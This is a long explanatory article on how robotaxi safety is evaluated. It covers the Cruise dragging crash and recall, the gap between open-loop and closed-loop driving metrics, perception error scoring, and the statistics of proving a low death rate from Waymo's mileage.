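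The staff were right that no software could reliably calculate where a person will land after tumbling over a moving car. Koopman accepts that this calculation may be impractical, but replies that the car can still slow down when a collision beside it looks likely. He considers it quite foreseeable that a car will throw a pedestrian into another lane, and thinks a robotaxi must respond sensibly to accidents it did not cause. The woman might also have noticed the Nissan and run back across the robotaxi's path.

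Koopman has the stronger case. The robotaxi's predictions already pointed to a collision between the woman and the Nissan, so it did not need to foresee anything unusual to slow down. Rarity is also a poor defence, because serious crashes are rare in ordinary driving and much of road safety is preventing them.

The dragging also required far fewer coincidences than the full sequence of events. In its recall report, Cruise wrote that the problem could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Someone who trips in front of a robotaxi could end up in that position without another car being involved.

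### Testing what happens after a collision

Koopman offers lessons rather than formal test procedures, but several tests follow from them:

- Another car hits a dummy in the next lane. The robotaxi should slow down even if it cannot predict where the dummy will land.
- Engineers delete the software's track of a pedestrian who was just beside the car. The robotaxi should act as though she is still nearby until it locates her.
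- A dummy lies under the car with only its legs visible to a side camera. The robotaxi should stay still.
- Engineers give the software a false impact location, a mislabelled lane edge, or both. Neither error should be enough to start the car moving while someone may be trapped.
- Remote operators, field staff and managers rehearse an injury crash, including the call to emergency services.

Some of these tests need real sensors or a faithful simulation of them, because an error-free list of objects would hide the position error that caused the dragging.

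Koopman recommends that after a crash that injures someone, a car not move without input from a human driver or a very fast response from a remote operator. Cruise's car contacted the company's remote assistance centre in Arizona but began pulling over without waiting for an answer. Staff there were connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the woman. A short wait might have given them time to keep it stationary.

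Remote confirmation would still depend on what the operators could see and what they were instructed to do. According to Cruise's internal interview notes, one operator saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps. Yet Koopman reports that Cruise's incident team initially rated the collision as minor, based on information from the centre. A bystander called emergency services about two minutes after the crash, but there is no sign that anyone working for Cruise did. Koopman therefore emphasises regular drills. He also argues that Cruise removed safety drivers from its cars too early. An attentive safety driver could probably have prevented the dragging, although the Tempe crash shows the danger of assuming that drivers will be attentive.

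### The suspension and the recall

The next day, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole crash for regulators, but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the video, and did not find that staff had intended to mislead them. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. To get them back, Cruise would have to show how it had tested and validated its changes. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

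In November, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems (Cruise, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). The company said that its update would have kept the car stationary after the San Francisco impact. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise installed the update in its supervised test fleet and promised to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to service.

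The recall addressed movement after a crash, but not the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk or its failure to slow for the collision developing beside it. NHTSA later closed its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing the recall and the end of the company's operations.

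## Driving models that score alike on recorded data and drive differently

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco each involved one car, so they cannot show how often a model with good test scores drives badly. Researchers have studied this by giving many driving models two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded data, and engineers compare its outputs with what the human driver did or with hand-made labels. The model's outputs do not change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car, usually in a simulator, so each output changes what it receives next.

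Open-loop tests are far faster than tests in simulation. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues needed about four minutes to score an object detector on recorded data and three days to test it in a simulated car.

### Equal steering error, unequal driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to steer a car from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. An automated expert supplied the throttle and brake. The open-loop score was the average squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's on recorded drives. In the closed-loop test, each network attempted 25 trips through a simulated town with traffic. The analysis focused on a town and weather absent from the training data.

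Among the better-scoring half of the results, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. (Correlations between error and driving quality are given here without their sign.) Three of the networks had almost the same steering error in the unfamiliar town, 0.0065 or 0.0066, but completed 1, 9 and 14 of their 25 trips. In a closer comparison of two networks with similar errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way.

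Better recordings made the open-loop score more informative. Its correlation with driving performance rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments where the researchers had disturbed the steering and the expert had to recover, and it reached 0.77 with footage from three cameras, two of them pointing 30 degrees to the side. Changing the error formula also helped. When the researchers tried to pick the best driver from a group of networks, they were right in 6 of 12 comparisons using squared error and in 10 using error relative to the size of the correct steering angle.

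### Better forecasts, worse driving

Five years later, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that a higher score of one kind could even go with a lower score of the other. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which gives planners the true positions of all objects. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's forecast matches the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort and a safe time gap from other vehicles, with heavy penalties for causing a collision or leaving the road. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

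| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 92 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules plus learned corrections) | 84 | 92 |

Across the first six planners, the rank correlation is about −0.77. PDM-Open, the best forecaster, receives only the car's own recent motion and the centre line of its route, so it has no information about other road users. IDM, a set of rules more than twenty years old, lost open-loop points in one scene for choosing a different lane from the human driver, although it stayed safely on the road.

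PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can double without any change in how the car drives. It takes the plan from PDM-Closed and adds learned corrections only to the part more than two seconds ahead. The corrections raised the score from 42 to 84, but the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so they did not affect the driving.

An exact replay of the human driver's path scored 94 in the closed-loop test when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, but 80 when they responded to the car.

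### How small errors grow

A model trained on careful human driving has few examples of a car that is already badly placed. If it steers slightly too far left, the next image comes from a position the human drivers were rarely in, and its next error is likely to be larger. In one nuPlan scene, PDM-Open was extrapolating its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road. Errors can't build up this way in an open-loop test, because every prediction starts from the human driver's actual position.

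Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University proved in 2010 that the expected number of bad steps can grow with the square of the drive's length. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability at most ε at each step while it is still on the expert's path. The probability that it has made a mistake by step *t* is then at most ε*t*. In the worst case it never recovers, and every later step is also bad. The expected number of bad steps in a drive of *T* steps is therefore at most ε(1 + 2 + … + *T*), or about ε*T*²/2.

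At ten decisions a second and one mistake per 10,000 decisions, this limit is about 0.5 bad steps in ten seconds and 18 in a minute. A model that always recovered at once would average 0.01 bad steps in ten seconds and 0.06 in a minute. A model at the limit could have the same open-loop error rate as one that always recovered, because the recordings do not test recovery.

This helps explain why Codevilla's recordings of recoveries and sideways views predicted driving better. Adding up each network's steering errors over several steps did not improve the prediction. The sum was meant to reveal a steady pull to one side, but it still used recorded drives, in which a network's errors do not affect where the car goes next.

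### How well newer scores predict driving

NAVSIM, a benchmark released in 2024, keeps the recorded images but no longer scores similarity to the human driver. The model proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simple simulation checks what would happen if the car followed it. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

where NC falls below 1 if the car causes a collision and DAC falls to 0 if it leaves the drivable area. TTC reflects the time to a possible collision, EP the progress made and C comfort. A safe path in a different lane can therefore score well. But the other vehicles keep to their recorded movements, and the test ends before the model has to deal with the consequences of its path.

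Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage, now part of NAVSIM v2. Before testing any model, they reconstruct the scene in three dimensions from the recorded images and render camera views from points up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver was four seconds later, and at different distances along the road. The model must plan again from each point. Points close to where its own first path ended count most, so a model that drifted left is scored mainly on how well it recovers from the left. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

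Across 83 planners, this score correlated at 0.89 with closed-loop results in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with those results. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring collisions and progress instead of imitation, and a smaller part came from testing recovery. Some of the planners were crude ones that held their current motion, which are easy to tell from good ones. All the planners worked from true object positions, so the comparison did not test whether the rendered images are realistic enough for a model that drives by camera.

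Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA where other road users react. Across the eight driving models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.90. In an overlapping set of seven models, they report a correlation of −0.36 between displacement from the human's path and Bench2Drive results, though their table gives about −0.14. Neither figure differs significantly from zero.

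A correlation of 0.90 from eight models is imprecise, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 0.5 to 0.98. NAVSIM ranked 3 of the 28 possible pairs in the opposite order to Bench2Drive, including the top two. SafeDrive had the best collision, road-keeping and time-to-collision scores of the eight but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises, but their data do not support that explanation well. SafeDrive scored higher for progress than two of the models that overtook it in the ranking, and according to the paper, the version of Bench2Drive used reports slow driving separately.

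A more plausible general explanation in the same paper is that the effects of small driving tendencies add up. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but over several minutes it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. Wang and colleagues present this as a possible cause they have not tested.

Predicting the Bench2Drive score is also different from predicting safety. The score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction, and the factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5. A car that hits a pedestrian but finishes its route scores 50, the same as one that stops safely halfway. NAVSIM's collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive score, partly because all eight models were within two percentage points of each other on the collision measure.

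Open-loop scores can now help separate good planners from bad ones, but they remain unreliable for choosing between two good ones. Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that found a regular relation between open-loop error and closed-loop failures as models of one design grew, but not across designs. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, and another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends backing them with at least one closed-loop test in which traffic reacts. All these studies used simulation for their closed-loop tests, so the results depend on how realistic the simulator is.

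### Missing one frame in a hundred

Object detectors have a similar problem, because their usual scores count errors frame by frame. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a stopped car in 1 per cent of them, which gives it a score of 99 per cent. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car for a given full second is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But if it always detects 99 of every 100 cars and never detects the other one, perhaps because of that car's colour or shape, its score is the same and it misses the car for a full second in one encounter in a hundred.

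Real detectors fall between these extremes. If *q* is the probability that one miss follows another, the probability of missing ten given frames in a row is 0.01 × *q*⁹. When *q* is 0.5, the average run of misses lasts two frames, and this probability is about 2 in 100,000. When *q* is 0.9, the average run lasts ten frames, or one second, and the probability is about 4 in 1,000. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres in one second.

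Misses tend to persist because a detector is likely to repeat an error when its input barely changes. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show a detector losing a distant car for three frames, probably in part because the car's black surface absorbed the lidar's light. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, note that position errors caused by rain or snow can reasonably be treated as independent from frame to frame, whereas errors caused by a car's reflective surface recur as long as that car is in view.

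Assuming that misses are independent can also cause errors in the tracker, the software that links detections over time. Motro and Ghosh calculate the effect of three misses on a tracker that initially assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the lost car's existence. If the tracker assumes independent misses 5 per cent of the time, that probability falls to 11 per cent. If it allows for persistent misses, the probability falls only to 87.5 per cent. Over whole recordings, though, allowing for persistent misses barely improved tracking accuracy, which rose from 86.4 to 86.6 per cent with a strong detector.

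Trackers can follow an object through a short run of missed detections but not a long one. In a worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested how such gaps affect driving. They connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and replaced its perception software with a model that made errors of a chosen frequency and length. The car followed another vehicle to a red light at least 30 times for each setting. Collisions fell as the car detected the vehicle in more frames, but only up to about 75 per cent of frames. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more, and a car that often missed the vehicle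 ahead could still avoid hitting it if each gap was short.

Short errors did cause a failure in another test, in which the software detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated her as a new object, much as Uber's car had done in Tempe. As the probability of this approached one half, the software could no longer estimate her speed, and the car did not brake. A recent position had been enough to avoid the vehicle ahead, which was already in the car's path, but the software needed an unbroken track of the pedestrian because she was still moving toward that path.

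Errors may also be more likely in the situations where they do the most harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) estimates a car's collision rate by multiplying its perception error rate by the probability of a dangerous situation. This assumes that the two are independent, but heavy rain can both hide a pedestrian and lengthen the braking distance.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

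Missing a parked car far away is usually harmless, while missing one that brakes just ahead may be fatal. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed weighting each error by how much it changes what the car would do. They trained a neural network to predict where a human driver would go, given the surrounding objects. To score a detector, they run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives a probability for every position the car might occupy over roughly the next four seconds. The score, called PKL, adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

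PKL = Σ *D*(*p*(position | true objects) ‖ *p*(position | detected objects))

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfect detector scores 0. Missing a near or fast vehicle raises PKL more than missing a distant or slow one, and no one has to write a rule for this. In a leading detector, the worst error identified using PKL was a phantom object directly in front of the car, which made the planner predict a stop.

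In a survey, online workers judged which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous in 75 scenes where PKL and a standard detection score ranked the sets differently. Their answers matched PKL's ranking 79 per cent of the time, though some workers' comments showed that they had misunderstood the task. The study did not test whether cars drive more safely when their detectors have a better PKL score.

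The planner's weaknesses also affect the score. A planner that, like Uber's in 2018, made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk might produce nearly the same plan whether or not the perception system detected the woman in Tempe, so a metric based on that planner would give almost no penalty for missing her. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore advises developers to verify the planner first and to compare scores only when they come from the same planner.

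Schreier and colleagues ran the missing driving test, though with simpler planner-based scores than PKL. They put 16 lidar detectors in turn into the same simulated car, drove it through 36 routes in CARLA with each detector, and compared the results with scores computed from the logs.

| Score on logged data | Correlation with overall driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
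| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Average precision combines missed and false detections, and the nuScenes score adds errors in position, size, heading and speed. Both scores predicted driving performance better than the planner-based scores in the last two rows. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study, but lowered its correlation with the overall driving score.

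These correlations may make all the scores look better than they are, because half the detectors were versions saved midway through training, which probably widened the range of quality. The study also used only one planner. PKL might have done better than the simpler scores, since it compares whole distributions instead of single paths, but this evidence gives no reason to think that planner-based scores have closed the gap. None of the scores in the table directly measures how long a detector keeps missing the same object, which mattered most in Piazzoni's car-following test.

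Some newer scores are computed without a planner. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, check whether the detected box fully covers the real object as seen from the car and places it no farther away than it really is. Combining this measure with the nuScenes score gave a correlation of 0.925 with collision rates in simulation, compared with 0.806 for the nuScenes score alone and 0.699 for average precision. Average precision had a correlation of 0.903 in Schreier's experiment, so a correlation from one set of detectors, planner and simulator may not hold for another. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses recorded data, and estimates how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision after each error. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors in detecting objects and lanes into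 a single score, but states that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

Knowledge of the planner may be more useful while the car is driving. The method in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests the planner with hypothetical objects to find where a missed object would change the car's behaviour, and directs the detector there. Of the perception methods compared in closed-loop tests on 155 Bench2Drive routes, it missed the fewest occasions that required braking and caused the fewest unnecessary hard stops. The steering ignored other road users in these tests, and the paper describes the tests as measuring braking behaviour, not driving safety.

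## Counting miles: how much driving shows that a vehicle is safe

If a finished car drives far enough on real streets, testers can compare its crash rate directly with that of human drivers, without relying on a simulator to be realistic. But serious crashes are rare per mile, even for human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A car several times more dangerous than a human driver could therefore well cover ten million miles without a death.

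### The failure-free distance

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far would be enough. Suppose that deaths occur independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then exp(−λ*n*). To show with confidence *C* that the true rate is below λ, the test must be so long that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 1 − *C* chance of finishing it without a death. Setting exp(−λ*n*) equal to 1 − *C* gives

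*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ

For 95 per cent confidence, dividing −ln(0.05), which is about 3.0, by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then.

The 95 per cent means that a car no better than the benchmark would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a car that passes is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

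The distance is also a minimum, because it assumes no deaths during the test. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also considered a car whose true death rate, λ, is 20 per cent below the human rate, *H*. Showing that this car is safer than human drivers takes roughly λ × (1.645 / (*H* − λ))² miles, or 5 billion. Even over that distance, the car would pass only about half the time, because chance would often push its death count above the expected 43. If a car's death rate is close to the human rate, measuring it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

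Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, simplify the formula to a rule of thumb that testing should cover at least three times the average distance between crashes. New York's medallion taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes involving death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an autonomous vehicle has no more of these crashes per mile would take 401 million miles of testing without one. Koopman and Wagner call even this optimistic, because it assumes that the test driving is representative and that failures occur independently. They recommend spending some of the testing effort trying to break the software, for instance by feeding it corrupted lidar data. In their experience, this often exposed defects that extensive field testing had missed.

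ISO 21448 contains a similar calculation for automatic emergency braking. Its example requires that the system brake without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions, and converts that limit into a test distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to shorten such test drives. It finds serious gaps in all of them, and finds no method that could fully replace driving on real roads.

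### A billion hours

Researchers studying aircraft software had faced the same problem in the early 1990s. A common target for flight-critical systems was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ an hour. By the formula above, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340 years for a thousand copies running continuously. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not establish such a rate. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. That method assumes the programs fail independently, which would be just as hard to show.

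Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers in London, reached a similar conclusion the same year by a different method. If an assessor knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing, a standard Bayesian calculation gives a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) that it will run for another *s* hours without failing. When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. A failure-free record is therefore weak evidence about any period much longer than the record.

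Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At an average speed of 25 mph, the US road death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 270 times the aviation limit. A large robotaxi fleet can also accumulate hours quickly.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. The count includes crashes that other people caused.

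| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo staff. The first, by Kusano and colleagues in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. Their 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction in that study. In the newer figures, single-vehicle crashes show a slightly larger reduction.

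Front-to-rear crashes improved least, probably because a car can do little about being hit from behind. Jang examined federal crash reports from all US robotaxi operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times as often as another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the ratio is 1. Abrupt braking by robotaxis could explain part of this difference, because it would cause more collisions from behind. Jang found no sign of that in how the cars were moving at impact, though the data aren't enough to rule it out.

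The pedestrian result is strong even though it is based on only seven crashes. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction is about 84 to 97 per cent, allowing only for chance variation in the count.

No independent study has yet confirmed it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read each crash report and kept those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. But the sample contained only one collision with a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate, and three with cyclists, compared with between two and three expected. Neither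 difference was statistically significant.

Waymo is the only US operator that publishes enough mileage data for such a comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the other operators' crash rates per mile.

### The human side of the comparison

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its robotaxis use, leaving out freeways. Robotaxis spend more time in busy districts, so Waymo weights the human figures for each area by that area's share of Waymo's mileage.

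By a federal estimate, people also do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, whereas robotaxi companies must report every alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two vehicles, while a robotaxi that collides with a human driver adds one vehicle to the robotaxi count. US police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing robotaxis with human crashes per mile makes the robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

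Geography makes a larger difference. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where robotaxis work. Waymo's approach is fairer because a taxi in a city centre faces more hazards per mile than a commuter in a suburb. But even if the lower benchmark is used, and corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's San Francisco rate would still be about 64 per cent below it.

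Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. Analysts caution that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The comparison is sound within those limits, but it gives little indication of how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter.

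The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring the effect on today's roads. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly address the point about old cars in a study of insurance claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars. There is no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues accept the average driver as a baseline, but caution that beating it does not make a robotaxi "safe".

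They also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their driverless sample were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the crashes with human drivers that Jang compared and in 28 per cent of those with driverless cars, but the driverless figure was 44 per cent when the car had passengers. Empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. These figures measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent.

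### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their benchmark is a poor match for Waymo's fleet because it covers all US roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, and counts people killed. The website Driverless Future objected that they should have counted fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. That objection is correct but incomplete, because a fair count must also include every vehicle in those crashes.

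*Rise of the machines* provides data for a closer comparison. In the areas and years studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, the failure-free distance for 95 per cent confidence falls to about 136 million miles, and human drivers would have had about six involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The probability of one or none would be 1.7 per cent, and of two or fewer, 6.2 per cent. So a record with one fatal crash would pass the usual test for a lower death rate, while two would just miss it.

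With numbers this small, a single crash can change the result even if it is poor evidence of how well the robotaxi drives. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method counts any crash that involves contact with its car, whoever caused it. This rule is fair because the human benchmark includes similar cases, but it takes many more miles for such crashes to average out.

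For now, the best evidence on deaths comes from crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's figures imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark. The count could rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries only if serious robotaxi crashes are as likely to be fatal as serious crashes by human drivers, and three crashes are too few to show whether they are.

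When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years without a death to match the average US driver. He assumed 5 to 7 miles per ride and a target of 300 million miles. Because its fleet has grown, Waymo has come within 30 million miles of that target sooner than forecast, though the forecast also required a record without deaths. Koopman called his assumptions wildly favourable, especially the assumption that software updates never introduce a defect. More driving does not remove the risk that an update will introduce one.

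### Software that changes during the count

The formula strictly applies to a single version, but the 271.3 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software and more than one generation of hardware. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions when they study safety technology such as automatic braking, and that recent miles dominate its total because the fleet has grown. It uses a separate safety case rather than the crash record to decide whether a new version is ready.

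Pooling miles across software versions is reasonable for judging the fleet's record so far, but it cannot show that next month's update will be as safe. Over 4 million miles, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, fewer than three. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so a severe general decline in safety would show up in injury crashes within weeks. A narrower fault might not show up that soon. For example, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, and kept doing so after a recall. No single version is likely to drive far enough to reveal a change in the death rate.

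The assumption of independence is also weaker for a fleet than for human drivers, because every car running the same software has the same faults. Snow or an unfamiliar road layout could expose a fault in many cars on the same day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates how much confidence remains when an assessor doubts that successive miles are independent. In its example of an autonomous car, even more driving is needed after failures that occur in a row.

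### Adding what is known before the drive

The zero-failure formula ignores anything known about the car before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a contributor to later work on the problem, argues that this is unrealistic, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The post adds that the ideal-case calculation is still useful for exposing claims of great safety that rest on far too little driving.

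Bayesian methods combine earlier evidence with the miles driven. They normally need a prior, a full probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, which nobody can honestly specify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the rate is below this limit". Many distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

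A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that an assessor is confident to degree θ that the death rate is at most ε, well below the human rate *p*. When a test produces no deaths, the least favourable distribution puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*. Bayes' theorem then gives the distance needed for confidence *C*:

*n* = [ln(*C*/(1 − *C*)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (*p* − ε)

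Suppose θ, the prior confidence that the car's fatality rate is no higher than ε, is 90 per cent, and ε is a hundredth of the human rate. Reaching 95 per cent confidence then takes 69 million miles, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares with RAND's 275 million. If θ is 50 per cent, the distance rises to 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure. If θ is 95 per cent, the car needs no test driving, because θ already equals the required confidence.

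The reduction in miles therefore comes from the prior, which someone has to justify with component tests, track tests and simulation, including simulation that makes rare crashes frequent. It is hard to justify 90 per cent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than people with such evidence, because test scores predict driving imperfectly even in a simulator. If the prior turns out to be too optimistic and 43 deaths occur, the method requires 10 to 20 times more miles than other statistical methods, because 43 deaths would be almost impossible for a car as safe as the assessor expected.

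### Gathering the evidence on public streets

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles to demonstrate a low death rate before releasing their cars. Waymo's record supports this conclusion, because the company gathered it while already carrying passengers past pedestrians who had not agreed to take part in a test.

Waymo responds to the suggestion that it should have waited by citing a later RAND study, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That argument works only if the cars are safer than people when they are deployed, which the miles were supposed to show. Waymo's stronger answer is that its safety case has to establish acceptable safety before a driverless release, with the crash record as a later check.

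A developer might instead start with a few cars and expand as each stage passes without a death. Koopman rejects this as a way to prove safety. He thinks it is unsafe to remove the driver to find out whether the car is safe, even if the fleet grows in stages. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has five times the average US death rate. It has a 58 per cent chance of completing a first stage of 10 million miles without a death and so moving on to the next. If the next stage is 30 million miles, it would result in 1.6 deaths on average.

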